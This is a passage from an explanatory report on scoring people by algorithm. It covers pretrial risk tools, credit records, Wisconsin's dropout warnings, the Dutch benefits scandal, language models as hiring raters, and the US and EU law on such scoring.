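Interviews also suggest that judges give risk scores limited weight. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), judges who thought aloud about cases looked first at the charge and the flag for violence. One "pretty much disregarded the risk scores" and read the list of risk factors instead. Another deferred to the tool when scores were very high or very low.

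Judges also overrule recommendations to jail people far more often than recommendations to release them. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* reports that judges rejected 12 percent of release recommendations for low-risk defendants and 54 percent of detention recommendations for high-risk ones. Most people labeled high risk were therefore not jailed. The judges had information the algorithm lacked, such as defendants' mental health, but 90 percent of them still did worse than the algorithm when they could overrule it.

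A score may matter more to judges who know less about the case. *Triage Score* (2026) describes a later trial of the Public Safety Assessment in four Utah counties, where judges make the first decision from paper files, without a hearing.

### When the law tells judges what to do with a score

Kentucky's experience suggests that a recommendation can affect judges more than the risk estimate behind it. In 2011, a court officer there would phone a judge within a day of an arrest, describe the case and perhaps mention the defendant's risk level. The level came from a 24-point checklist, on which 0 to 5 was low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 or more high. That June, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, while the checklist stayed the same.

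Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared about 131,000 cases from before and after the change. Release without money bail rose by about 50 percent among low- and moderate-risk defendants relative to high-risk ones, for whom the law recommended nothing. Part of that rise may have come from judges who had never asked for the risk level and now had to hear it. After accounting for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. The recommendation also had an effect in minor cases where the defendant had no risk factors and the judge could have learned nothing new from the risk level.

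Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protects judges from blame. In a simplified version of the model, a judge demands money bail if

$$mB > jD$$

where *m* is the chance that the defendant will miss court or commit a crime if released without it, and *B* is the blame the judge would then face. On the other side, *j* is the chance that the defendant can't pay and stays in jail, and *D* is what jailing someone costs the judge. Suppose *m* is 0.15, *B* is 10, *j* is 0.5 and *D* is 2. The left side is 1.5 and the right side is 1, so the judge demands money. If the judge can say that the law recommended release, *B* might fall to 6. The left side drops to 0.9 and the defendant goes home, although nobody's estimate of the risk has changed.

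The legislature's choice of cut-off was a policy decision. About 90 percent of cases scored below 14 points, but judges had been releasing only 32 percent without money bail. To preserve that rate, the recommendation would have had to cover only scores below 4.

More than half of the initial effect had disappeared by early 2016, according to a study by the law professor Megan Stevenson cited in The Intercept (2020). Another study found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a "moderate" score and set cash bail when the defendant was Black.

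### What jail does to defendants

Judges try to jail the riskier defendants, so comparing people who were jailed with people who were released is a poor way to measure the effect of jail. *The Effects of Pre-Trial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, 2016) avoids this problem by comparing defendants assigned to different judges. Courts assign bail cases to judges almost at random, and some judges are much stricter than others, so similar defendants are jailed or released depending on who hears the case.

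Being jailed before trial made people more likely to be convicted, mainly because more of them pleaded guilty. It reduced missed court dates and crime while their cases were open, but had no detectable effect on crime afterwards.

Pretrial detention also seems to make people less likely to work. Dobbie and Yang (2021), in *The Economic Costs of Pretrial Detention*, report that people held before trial were nearly 10 percentage points less likely to have a formal job. That is a large drop for a group in which only 32 percent had worked in the year before their arrest. Dobbie and Yang estimate that three days in jail reduce earnings and benefits by an average of $29,000 over a working life, but warn that the estimates behind this figure are noisy. The results apply to defendants whom some judges would jail and others would release. Those are also the people whose treatment a score is most likely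 to change.

A 2025 study by DeMichele, Silver and Labrecque, which APPR summarizes, points to more harm. It found that people who spent more than a week in jail had roughly 50 percent higher odds of missing a court date or being arrested than similar people who got out within a day. If 20 percent of those released within a day missed court or were arrested, about 27 percent of those held longer would have. But judges may have held people for reasons that don't appear in the records, and those people might have done worse anyway. The comparison between strict and lenient judges largely avoids this problem, so its finding of no detectable effect on later crime deserves more weight.

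Evidence from releases fits that finding. *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright, 2025) examines a Kentucky program that automatically released people arrested for low-level offenses. The program cut the total hours people spent in jail by 43 percent. The rate of missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, and the rate of new arrests rose by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points.

When a prediction of crime leads to jail, it becomes less likely to come true while the person is locked up, and jail probably has little effect on whether it comes true afterwards. But jail can raise the person's next score. The Public Safety Assessment counts earlier convictions, so someone who pleads guilty to get out of jail will look riskier if arrested again, whether or not they have become riskier. Kentucky's checklist also included a verified address and means of support, and people can lose both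 in jail.

### Interest rates and erased bankruptcies

Herrine argues that real lenders do what the imaginary bank did, and that even accurate scores can trap risky borrowers in repeated default. Higher interest could plausibly cause a default. A three-year loan of $10,000 costs about $313 a month at 8 percent interest and $398 at 25 percent, so a household with $350 a month to spare could repay the loan only at the lower rate.

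Experiments that change borrowers' interest rates give mixed support to this argument. The economist Sara Castellanos and her colleagues studied a large trial with new credit card customers in Mexico and found that big differences in the rate had only a weak effect on default. Will Dobbie and Jae Song found that reducing future interest helped Americans who were already struggling with card debt to repay, but immediately lowering their monthly payments did not. Higher interest can evidently cause some defaults, but neither trial provides evidence that it doubles them, as it did in the bank example.

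American law also creates something close to an experiment by requiring credit bureaus to delete old bankruptcies. The borrower hasn't changed, but lenders no longer see the bankruptcy flag. In 2004 the economist David Musto found that credit scores and card limits jumped when the flag disappeared. In the longer run, these borrowers fell behind more often than their full records would have predicted. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the flag was causing their defaults, since removing it should then have made them less likely to default. Its removal may have led them to borrow more than they could repay.

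The effect of a bad credit record on work differs between countries. Dobbie and other economists compared American bankruptcies that come off the record after seven years with those that come off after ten. Removing the bankruptcy from the record raised credit scores and borrowing but left employment and earnings unchanged. In Sweden, Marieke Bos, Emily Breza and Andres Liberman found that past defaulters whose records stayed visible for an extra year were about 3 percentage points less likely to have a job. This may be partly because some employers check credit records.

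A bad credit record clearly limits what people can borrow, and in Sweden it also reduced their chances of work. The evidence indicates that high interest rates make borrowers modestly more likely to default, which is the outcome the score predicts. It does not show that most risky borrowers would repay if lenders treated them as safe.

### A dropout warning in Wisconsin

A school that identifies a student as likely to drop out wants to prevent it. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran a Dropout Early Warning System, which used more than 40 facts about each middle school student to estimate the chance of graduating on time. It labeled each student low, moderate or high risk, and school staff could log in to see the labels.

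*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) found that the system ranked students well. Nearly 97 percent of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83 percent of moderate-risk and fewer than 70 percent of high-risk students. When one student in a pair graduated on time and the other did not, the system had rated the second student as higher risk about 80 percent of the time.

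To find out whether the labels helped, the researchers checked whether graduation rates jumped at the cut-off between high and moderate risk. The system added about 3 percentage points, as a margin of error, to a student's estimated chance of graduating, and labeled the student high risk if the result was below 78.5 percent. A student with an estimated chance of 75.4 percent was therefore labeled high risk, while a nearly identical student at 75.6 percent was labeled moderate risk.

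Among 1,888 students near this line, the high-risk label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2 to 11.6. At the line between low and moderate risk, the estimate was 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1. An increase of 5 points would be valuable, since it is about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation rate and one at the 85th. The warning may have been self-defeating, as its designers hoped, but the data are also compatible with no effect or slight harm.

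Earlier trials elsewhere were not much more encouraging. Perdomo and colleagues describe one in 73 schools across three Midwestern states. After a year, schools that received a warning system had slightly fewer chronically absent students but no fewer suspensions or low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results.

One possible reason is that a warning does not itself provide help, such as tutoring. Wisconsin's education department advised schools to start with high-risk students, but according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department did not tell schools how to act on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what they did. The ranking also put some students in the wrong order. Among students who really had an 80 percent chance of graduating, the system predicted a chance of about 35 percent for white students and about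 60 percent for others, so a school that started with the students ranked most at risk would have reached the white students first.

The label could also harm students if it leads teachers to expect less of them. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues cite the Pygmalion effect, in which people perform better when others expect more of them, and low expectations might make them perform worse. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) quotes a former Wisconsin student who thought her schools had probably seen her as high risk as saying, "you're already labeling them". The Wisconsin estimates show no sign of a large harm of this kind, at least for students near the cut-offs.

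Perdomo and colleagues doubt that schools need individual scores. Facts about a school and its district, such as size, budget and poverty rate, predict dropout almost as well as the full system, because students in the same school have similar chances of graduating whatever their test scores. Five schools account for 10 percent of Wisconsin's dropouts. The state could send help to those schools without telling anyone that a particular student is likely to drop out.

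### Dutch parents treated as fraudsters

Wisconsin's officials meant to help the people they flagged, whereas the Dutch tax authority, starting in 2013, used a risk model to choose which childcare benefit claims to check. The model scored claims by how likely they were to contain errors, and lack of Dutch nationality counted as a sign of risk. Officials reviewed the claims with the highest scores without knowing why they had scored high.

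Under a very harsh reading of the rules, a parent who had left out a signature or paid slightly too little of their own share could lose the whole year's benefit. Many families had to pay back tens of thousands of euros. If officials decided that a parent had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, they also refused the usual repayment plan. Parents scored as having a high risk of error were thus judged to have bad character, and ordinary paperwork problems left them with debts they could not pay.

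A parliamentary inquiry condemned the affair as an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality data. The model was only one cause of the harm. Investigators also pursued whole childcare agencies and treated the parents who used them as suspects, so some families would have suffered even without a risk score.

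Checks like these can make a prediction look right without changing how anyone behaves. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 claims contain a mistake, for both Dutch citizens and foreigners, but officials check half of the foreigners' claims and 5 percent of the citizens'. They will find about 50 mistakes per 1,000 claims among foreigners and 5 among citizens. A model trained on those records, with unchecked claims counted as correct, will rate foreigners as ten times as likely to make mistakes. The financial ruin was real, but the outcome the model predicted was mistakes in claims.

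### Why these effects are hard to measure

Each person gets only one treatment, so nobody sees what would have happened under another. Suppose a judge jails 60 of 100 high-risk defendants and releases 40, of whom 10 commit a new crime. Based on the court's records, the group's true risk could be anywhere from 10 percent, if none of the 60 would have done so if released, to 70 percent, if all of them would have. As Albright notes, this gives judges a reason to be strict, because a release that ends badly looks like a mistake, while no one can show that a jailed defendant would have behaved well.

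A forecast can also look wrong because acting on it helped prevent the predicted outcome. The hospital predicted a 30 percent risk of return, and its extra care cut the figure to 15 percent. An official who judged the forecasts by their accuracy might have scrapped them, even though they had helped reduce returns.

Randomizing who gets a score helps measure the score's effect, but people carry what they learn from one case to the next. The Dane County judge saw the score in about half of the cases. If the judge learned from the printouts to pay more attention to missed hearings, decisions in the other half would have changed too, and the trial would have understated the score's effect. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulations based on the Dane County data to examine how judges' biases shift such estimates.

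Trials of ordinary size can also miss small effects. Suppose a "high risk" label makes jail 5 percentage points more likely, and jail makes a person 10 points less likely to have a job. The label then lowers employment by half a point on average, or one job for every 200 people labeled. A trial would need well over 100,000 people in each group to detect that reliably, so researchers usually study separately whether the score changes the decision, as Imai's team did with judges, and whether the decision changes the outcome, as Dobbie's did with jail. However, the people whose treatment a score changes may not be the ones in the second study.

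A better design varies the treatment among people with different scores. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025) describes a trial in Johnson County, where a model ranks about 27,000 people who have been in the county's jail in the past three years and are now out. Each month a crisis team prioritizes 100 of them for outreach. The researchers randomly assigned people to the trial or to a comparison group, and the trial includes people at high, medium and low predicted risk. It can therefore test whether outreach keeps people out of jail and whether it helps those with the highest scores most. People with the highest scores may not benefit most, since they may need far more than a phone call.

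## AI systems as raters of people, and the law on scoring

The people who build credit scores and tools like the Public Safety Assessment choose a few features and check them against what later happened. An employer can skip that work by using a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The model can rate someone from a cover letter or interview transcript, and related systems analyze voices and photographs. The employer can ask the model to rate almost anything, including honesty, even if nobody has tested whether it can do so accurately.

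AI ratings are also cheap. Having ChatGPT grade workers' captions cost Almog's team about a third of a cent each. At that price, an employer who used to assess only a few finalists can assess every applicant.

AI systems can also rate people in words. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) summarizes a lawsuit against Eightfold, whose software labels applicants with terms such as "team player" or "introvert" before a human reviews their applications. Someone who sees a credit score of 580 has to decide for themselves whether the borrower is irresponsible, but a recruiter who reads "introvert" is given a judgment of character and may never learn what it was based on.

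### How language models rate people

Language models can be very consistent raters. In *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?*, Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues (2026) asked 34 models to rate each of 12 invented students three times, on a scale from 1 to 7, for how likable and easy to get along with they seemed. Agreement between the repeated ratings averaged 0.965, where 1 means identical ratings each time. By contrast, the human recruiters in Avery's hiring study gave scores that varied with the time of day.

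A model can give the same wrong rating three times, though. Mahmud and colleagues wrote the profiles to convey traits such as warmth, entitlement and aggression, so the models had much clearer evidence than a cover letter usually gives. The study also measured likability, which does not establish whether someone is honest.

When 198 people rated six of the characters, their ratings put the characters in much the same order as the models' ratings did. But the models rated the appealing characters higher than people did, and the unappealing ones lower. An employer who saw only a model's ratings might therefore see bigger differences between applicants than human readers would.

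The models' average ratings also differed, from 3.87 for the strictest to 5.09 for the most lenient. If an employer rejected everyone below 4.5 and then switched from a lenient model to a strict one, many applicants who would have passed before would now fail.

Changing the gender of a character's name and pronouns made almost no difference. The average rating from 14 models was 4.22 for the original versions and 4.21 for the swapped ones. This is reassuring about gender in this task, but the experiment did not test race. Mahmud and colleagues cite a 2024 study by An and colleagues in which models' hiring decisions varied with the gender, race and ethnicity associated with names, though the effect depended partly on how the researchers worded the request. An employer can't assume that a model that passed one bias test will pass another with different instructions.

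Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found that language models usually chose résumés they had generated over human-written ones, even when the content was equally good. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés. For example, if 20 of every 100 applicants who wrote their own were shortlisted, 25 to 32 of every 100 who used the employer's model would be.

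Rewriting a résumé for this reason is gaming, since the applicant's qualifications stay the same. Applicants also benefit if they correctly guess which model the employer uses, and guessing is easier when many employers use the same one.

### One model, many employers

When many institutions use the same model, its mistakes fall repeatedly on the same people. Suppose a screening tool wrongly rejects 10 of every 100 qualified applicants, and each applicant tries five employers. If every employer uses a different tool and the tools' mistakes are unrelated, only about one qualified applicant in 100,000 is wrongly rejected by all five. If all five use the same tool and it gives the same answer every time, 10 in 100 are rejected everywhere they apply. Each employer wrongly rejects 10 percent of qualified applicants in both cases, so none could detect the problem by checking its own decisions.

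Using different models might not help much, because an applicant whom one model rates badly can't count on an independent judgment from the next. In Mahmud and colleagues' study, the average correlation between two models' rankings of the students was 0.95, even though the models came from many companies. Models may agree less about real applicants, since applicants for one job are probably harder to tell apart than those students, and the models disagreed more about characters with both good and bad qualities.

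Employers can also set up the same software differently. Workday, which sells human resources software, makes this point in defending itself against a lawsuit over its screening tools. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of the company's court filings, reports that more than 11,500 organizations use Workday's software and that each decides whether to turn on the AI features and how to configure them. One feature compares a résumé with a particular job posting, so the same person should get different results for different jobs. The danger is greatest for ratings that don't depend on the job, such as a general judgment of someone's personality.

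### Personality from a photograph

In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (2026), Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues produced a general rating of this kind from photographs alone. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, the researchers trained a neural network on photographs of people who had also taken a standard personality test, which measures openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They used the network to estimate these traits from the LinkedIn photographs of 96,000 MBA graduates, and compared the estimates with the graduates' careers.

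The estimates predicted the rank of the school a person had attended, their pay and how their career progressed. They predicted these about as well as race, attractiveness or educational background did, and were only weakly related to test scores. People whose faces the network rated as more extraverted tended to earn more and hold more senior jobs. Those rated as more conscientious changed jobs less often.

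These results don't show that the network can detect character. None of the MBA graduates took a personality test, so the study links their careers only to personality traits the network estimated from photographs. If the managers who set pay and award promotions favor people who look outgoing, a photograph will predict pay even if it reveals nothing about how someone behaves. Knowledge at Wharton also mentions research linking "babyfaced" features to perceptions of warmth and naivety, which may influence how people with such faces come to behave.

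An employer who hired on this basis could turn existing favoritism into a rule and then find that the rule predicts success. Comparing the estimates with grades given to the work by someone who never saw the worker would help separate the two explanations.

Guenzel and colleagues warn that industry's growing use of such tools raises concerns about discrimination and individual autonomy, and they don't want employers to treat their study as support for hiring people based on their faces. Guenzel also worries that personal growth could go unrewarded because it doesn't show in a photograph. A graduate who becomes better organized would get the same rating as before, but might get a better one by paying for a more flattering portrait.

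### Why people object to machines scoring their morals

Many people dislike the idea of AI judging their character. In a survey for Purcell and Bonnefon's *Humans feel too special for machines to score their morals* (2023), 446 people in Britain rated how acceptable it would be for AI to score various traits. For moral traits, 40 percent of answers were on the unacceptable side and 26 percent on the acceptable side. People objected somewhat less to AI scoring other personality traits and more to it scoring mental health. Those who expected the AI to be accurate found the scoring more acceptable.

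Purcell and Bonnefon think many people expect AI scoring of their morals to be inaccurate because they overestimate how unusual their morals are. To test this, they took existing answers from 131,015 people to 30 questions about moral preferences and sorted the people into 16 profiles, according to whether each person scored high or low on care, fairness, loyalty and authority. New participants answered the same questions, saw their own profile, and guessed how common it was. In the first group of 495, 88 percent guessed too low. A second group of 496 made the same mistake, even though they could earn money for a correct guess.

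In a final study, 506 people tended to think AI would make more errors with unusual moral profiles than with typical ones. The more strongly they believed this, the worse they expected AI to do at judging their own profile. The relationship was fairly weak, and it isn't proof that feeling special causes people to object.

People could also be right to doubt the AI even if they are wrong about their profile. The sixteen profiles are very coarse, and two people who both value loyalty and fairness may have missed a payment for different reasons. The car insurance dispute was about such circumstances, including the death of a spouse. Someone with ordinary morals who has had an unusual year has good reason to doubt that a score will take it into account.

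Purcell and Bonnefon expect resistance to continue even if AI becomes more accurate, because people will probably still want to feel unique. But resistance matters only if people can refuse, and an applicant who needs the job may have little choice. Many people also don't know that software is rating them.

### An old American law on character

The Fair Credit Reporting Act, the main American law on such reports, covers reports on a person's "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living" as well as on credit, if someone uses them to decide about a loan, insurance or a job. The law is this broad because, when Congress passed it in 1970, reporting companies sold employers, insurers and lenders a good deal of gossip. Senator William Proxmire, who sponsored it, described one company with files on 45 million people. The files covered drinking, adultery, reputation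 and morals, and the company had gathered much of this by talking to neighbors.

An employer who wants such a report must tell the applicant and get permission. Before rejecting someone because of it, the employer must give the applicant a copy and time to respond. If the employer then rejects the applicant, it must send another notice, as the law firm Fisher Phillips (2026) explains. The company that supplies the report must let people see their information and dispute mistakes.

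Two job seekers, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, argue that this law applies to AI ratings. Their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026) alleges that Eightfold gathers information from sources such as social media profiles and location data, and gives each applicant a score from 0 to 5 for "likelihood of success". It claims that employers often reject applicants with low scores before anyone reads their applications, and that applicants cannot see or correct these reports.

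Eightfold denies the allegations. It says its platform uses data "intentionally shared by candidates or provided by our customers", according to National Law Review. In April 2026 Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it makes software for employers' internal use and is not a consumer reporting agency, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026).

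Whether Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency depends largely on where its information comes from and what it does with it. The law defines such an agency as a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply reports to others. If Eightfold combines an application with material it has collected elsewhere and sells employers the resulting score, it looks a lot like the companies Proxmire described. If it only helps an employer sort the résumés that applicants sent, it looks more like a supplier of office software, such as a spreadsheet program.

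In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, issued guidance that supported the broader reading. The bureau said a company might count as an agency if it collected people's data to train an algorithm that scores workers. It withdrew the guidance in May 2025. The withdrawal did not change the statute, so the court still has to interpret it.

Kistler and Bhaumik need to show that Eightfold supplied consumer reports without following the required procedures, but not that the scores are biased or even wrong. The law allows damages of $100 to $1,000 for each willful violation, so a case covering a million applicants, with one willful violation each, could cost $100 million to $1 billion. Even a complete victory might not affect employers that paste résumés into a chatbot and write their own instructions, because they may not be buying a report from anyone.

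### Whether the software or the employer decides

In 2023, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday for discrimination. He says that employers using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The case relies mainly on disparate impact, a legal doctrine under which a selection method can be unlawful if it disproportionately excludes a protected group without good reason, even if no one intended it to.

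Workday has argued throughout that employers make the hiring decisions. Bloomberg Government's *Workday Loses Bid to Toss Bias Claims Over AI Hiring Tools* (2024) reported that in July 2024 the court let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acts as its customers' agent. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed people aged 40 or over to join the age claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that Mobley had to meet only a lenient standard at that stage.

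On June 22, 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the plaintiffs could also sue under California law over jobs in other states, because Workday allegedly runs its screening from California. She also let the plaintiffs pursue a claim that the software can screen out people with disabilities by relying on indirect signs of illness, such as gaps in employment. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Workday's reply that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age, or disability".

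But software can ignore disability and still penalize its consequences. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) lists medical leave and patterns of treatment and recovery among the signs that the plaintiffs describe. An employer who reads a resulting gap in employment as unreliability makes the same mistake as a landlord who blames an applicant's character for payments missed during an illness.

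More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to break up this group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for much larger classes covering race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000. The company also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data did not include it, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. Workday adds that the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that had not.

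The last point is weak evidence either way, because most job applications are rejected or get no reply. The lack of proof that the AI scored particular people is a bigger problem for the plaintiffs. It also shows how hard it is to challenge an undisclosed rating. Judge Lin is due to hear both requests on March 9, 2027. As of December 2026, no court had decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

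American governments disagree about how far the law should go. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) describes an April 2025 executive order that made disparate impact cases a lower priority for federal agencies. Connecticut, by contrast, has since October 2026 barred employers from defending themselves against a discrimination claim by pointing out that they used an automated tool.

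### European bans and a ruling on credit scores

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, has banned some uses of AI to rate people over time on their social behavior or personality. Such a rating is illegal if it leads to worse treatment in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to worse treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behavior. The ban covers companies as well as governments.

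This comes close to a ban on harmful off-label use. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of a life insurer that uses unrelated spending data from a bank to refuse customers or charge them more. A landlord's use of an ordinary credit score is a harder case, because unpaid debts have some connection with unpaid rent. A scheme like Meritown's, which links everyday conduct to discounts on heating, might escape the ban if people wrote all its rules and it used no AI.

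The Act also bans AI that predicts, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime. A tool like the Public Safety Assessment would probably remain legal, because it is used on people under arrest, counts factors such as past convictions, and leaves the decision to a judge.

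AI that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness is generally legal but counts as high-risk. Its makers will have to check their data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them to December 2, 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, they start on August 2, 2028.

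Until then, Europeans depend mostly on data protection law, which the EU's Court of Justice strengthened in December 2023. After a bank refused her a loan, a German woman asked SCHUFA, the country's main credit bureau, how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the weights secret. EU law restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone. SCHUFA said it made no decisions because it only supplied a number to the bank.

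The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had nobody to hold responsible, because the bank couldn't explain the score and the bureau wouldn't have had to. These decisions are still allowed in some cases, such as when the person explicitly consents, but the person then has a right to human intervention and to contest the result.

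Workday's defense resembles SCHUFA's. Workday says it is a vendor and made none of the disputed decisions. In SCHUFA's case, the European court looked at what the recipient does with the score. If other courts did the same, an employer who rejected nearly everyone below a certain rating would struggle to claim that a person had made the choice.

### Limits on use and on old records

The simplest safeguard is to stop people from using a score for decisions it wasn't built for. This would prevent judgments with little evidence behind them, such as the belief that a job applicant with card debt will steal. It could also help lenders, because borrowers would have less reason to game a score that mattered only for loans.

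The harm from banning a kind of data depends on what people use instead. Bans on credit checks in hiring, for example, seem to have hurt Black job seekers. An employer who can't see a credit report can also give a résumé to a language model, which may infer money trouble from a gap in employment or a series of short-term addresses. The European rule avoids this problem by restricting what a rating can lead to, whatever data went into it. But someone then has to decide which contexts are related, and companies won't know in advance how courts will rule.

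Removing old records gives people a fresh start. Someone who defaulted at 25 and has paid reliably ever since stops losing flats and loans over it, and has more reason to keep paying. Lenders and other borrowers bear the cost. Suppose 900 borrowers have clean histories and a default rate of 5 percent, while 100 have an old bankruptcy and a rate of 12 percent. If lenders can't tell the two groups apart, they face a combined default rate of 5.7 percent, so borrowing becomes slightly more expensive for the 900 and much cheaper for the 100. Evidence from bankruptcies erased from American credit records suggests that this cost is real.

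How long to keep a record is partly a moral choice, because it depends on how much disadvantage the 900 should bear. On the same day as its ruling on scores, the EU court decided that credit bureaus could not keep records of a person's release from debt in insolvency longer than the public register did. SCHUFA had kept them for three years and the register for six months.

Expiry rules worked well when a few bureaus held the information. A company that gathers material from the web may find an old news story or an angry post from a former landlord long after the official record has expired. An expiry rule for AI raters therefore has to cover the sources they use, and enforcing it would require inspecting what the company collects.

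### Disclosure and audits

Telling people that software rated them, and on what basis, lets them find mistakes and correct false beliefs about what it rewards. It can also increase trust, as in the Munich experiment. The drawback is that it can help people game the rating, though the Kenyan experiment suggests that a rule designed with gaming in mind can limit the damage.

With a language model, there may be no short formula to disclose. The model can write an explanation, but it may not describe what produced the rating. Showing the applicant how the rating changes when the facts change would be more useful. For example, an employer could resubmit a résumé with the employment gap removed and compare the ratings. Because models' ratings tend to be stable from one run to the next, a large difference would suggest that the gap mattered, and each test would cost little. In a 2025 case about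 an automated credit check for a phone contract, the EU court said that this sort of information could be an adequate explanation, but that handing over a complicated formula would not be.

Since 2023, New York City has required employers to tell applicants in advance that they use an automated hiring tool, and to publish a yearly audit of its results for bias. The state comptroller found in December 2025 that enforcement had been "ineffective", citing misdirected complaints and superficial reviews of the audits. According to *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026), the city began proactive investigations and issued its first real fines in 2026.

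Even a careful audit can miss discrimination if it combines different jobs. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white applicants apply for each of two jobs:

| | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Office job | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Both jobs together | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 |

The combined figures are equal, but the tool selects Black applicants for the office job half as often as white applicants. Sellers mentions Stanford research that found this kind of problem, where a tool passes an overall audit but systematically screens out Black applicants. Auditing each job separately would reveal the problem, but the figures would be very uncertain for an employer with few applicants per job.

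### Appeals and human review

A right to appeal works best against factual errors. Equifax, a large American credit bureau, agreed to pay $100 million to settle a lawsuit over a coding error that sent lenders inaccurate credit scores for three weeks in 2022, according to Law360's *Equifax Agrees To $100M Deal To End Credit Score Error Suit*. A borrower who checked their score a month later might have seen nothing wrong, so people need to know the score the lender received to challenge such a mistake.

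Appeals alone leave most errors in place, because few people appeal. If a tool wrongly rejects 300 applicants and 30 of them successfully appeal, the other 270 remain rejected. Those who appeal may also be the most confident or best informed, just as the applicants whom hiring professionals excused were those who knew to mention a divorce. An appeal does far more good if the company also checks everyone else's rating for the same error. When several employers use the same model, the correction should reach all of them so that the applicant doesn't have to win the same appeal at each one.

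A judgment of character is much harder to appeal than a factual error. An applicant can prove that a debt belongs to someone else or that a date is wrong, but no document proves that someone isn't an introvert or would be loyal. The American right to dispute inaccurate information was designed for facts, so it may give little protection against judgments of character, which a language model can produce most easily. If a company had to attach the evidence for each label, the applicant would at least have something to answer.

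Human review can catch unusual circumstances that a score ignores, but most judges who could overrule a pretrial algorithm did worse than the algorithm alone. Reviewers who see the AI's rating first may also agree with it without judging for themselves. A bill that California's legislature passed in August 2026 is meant to prevent this when employers fire or discipline workers. Mills writes that the bill would require someone to verify an automated decision using other information, such as the employee's work or a manager's evaluation.

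Checking everyone in this way would remove much of the saving that led the employer to use AI. At five minutes each, reading 1,000 applications takes about 83 hours. Reviewing only those near the cut-off takes less time but misses people the tool mistakenly rated very low. An employer could also have someone read 50 randomly chosen rejected applications without seeing the ratings. That would take about four hours, and if five of the 50 deserved an interview, the employer would know that the tool was probably turning away many more.
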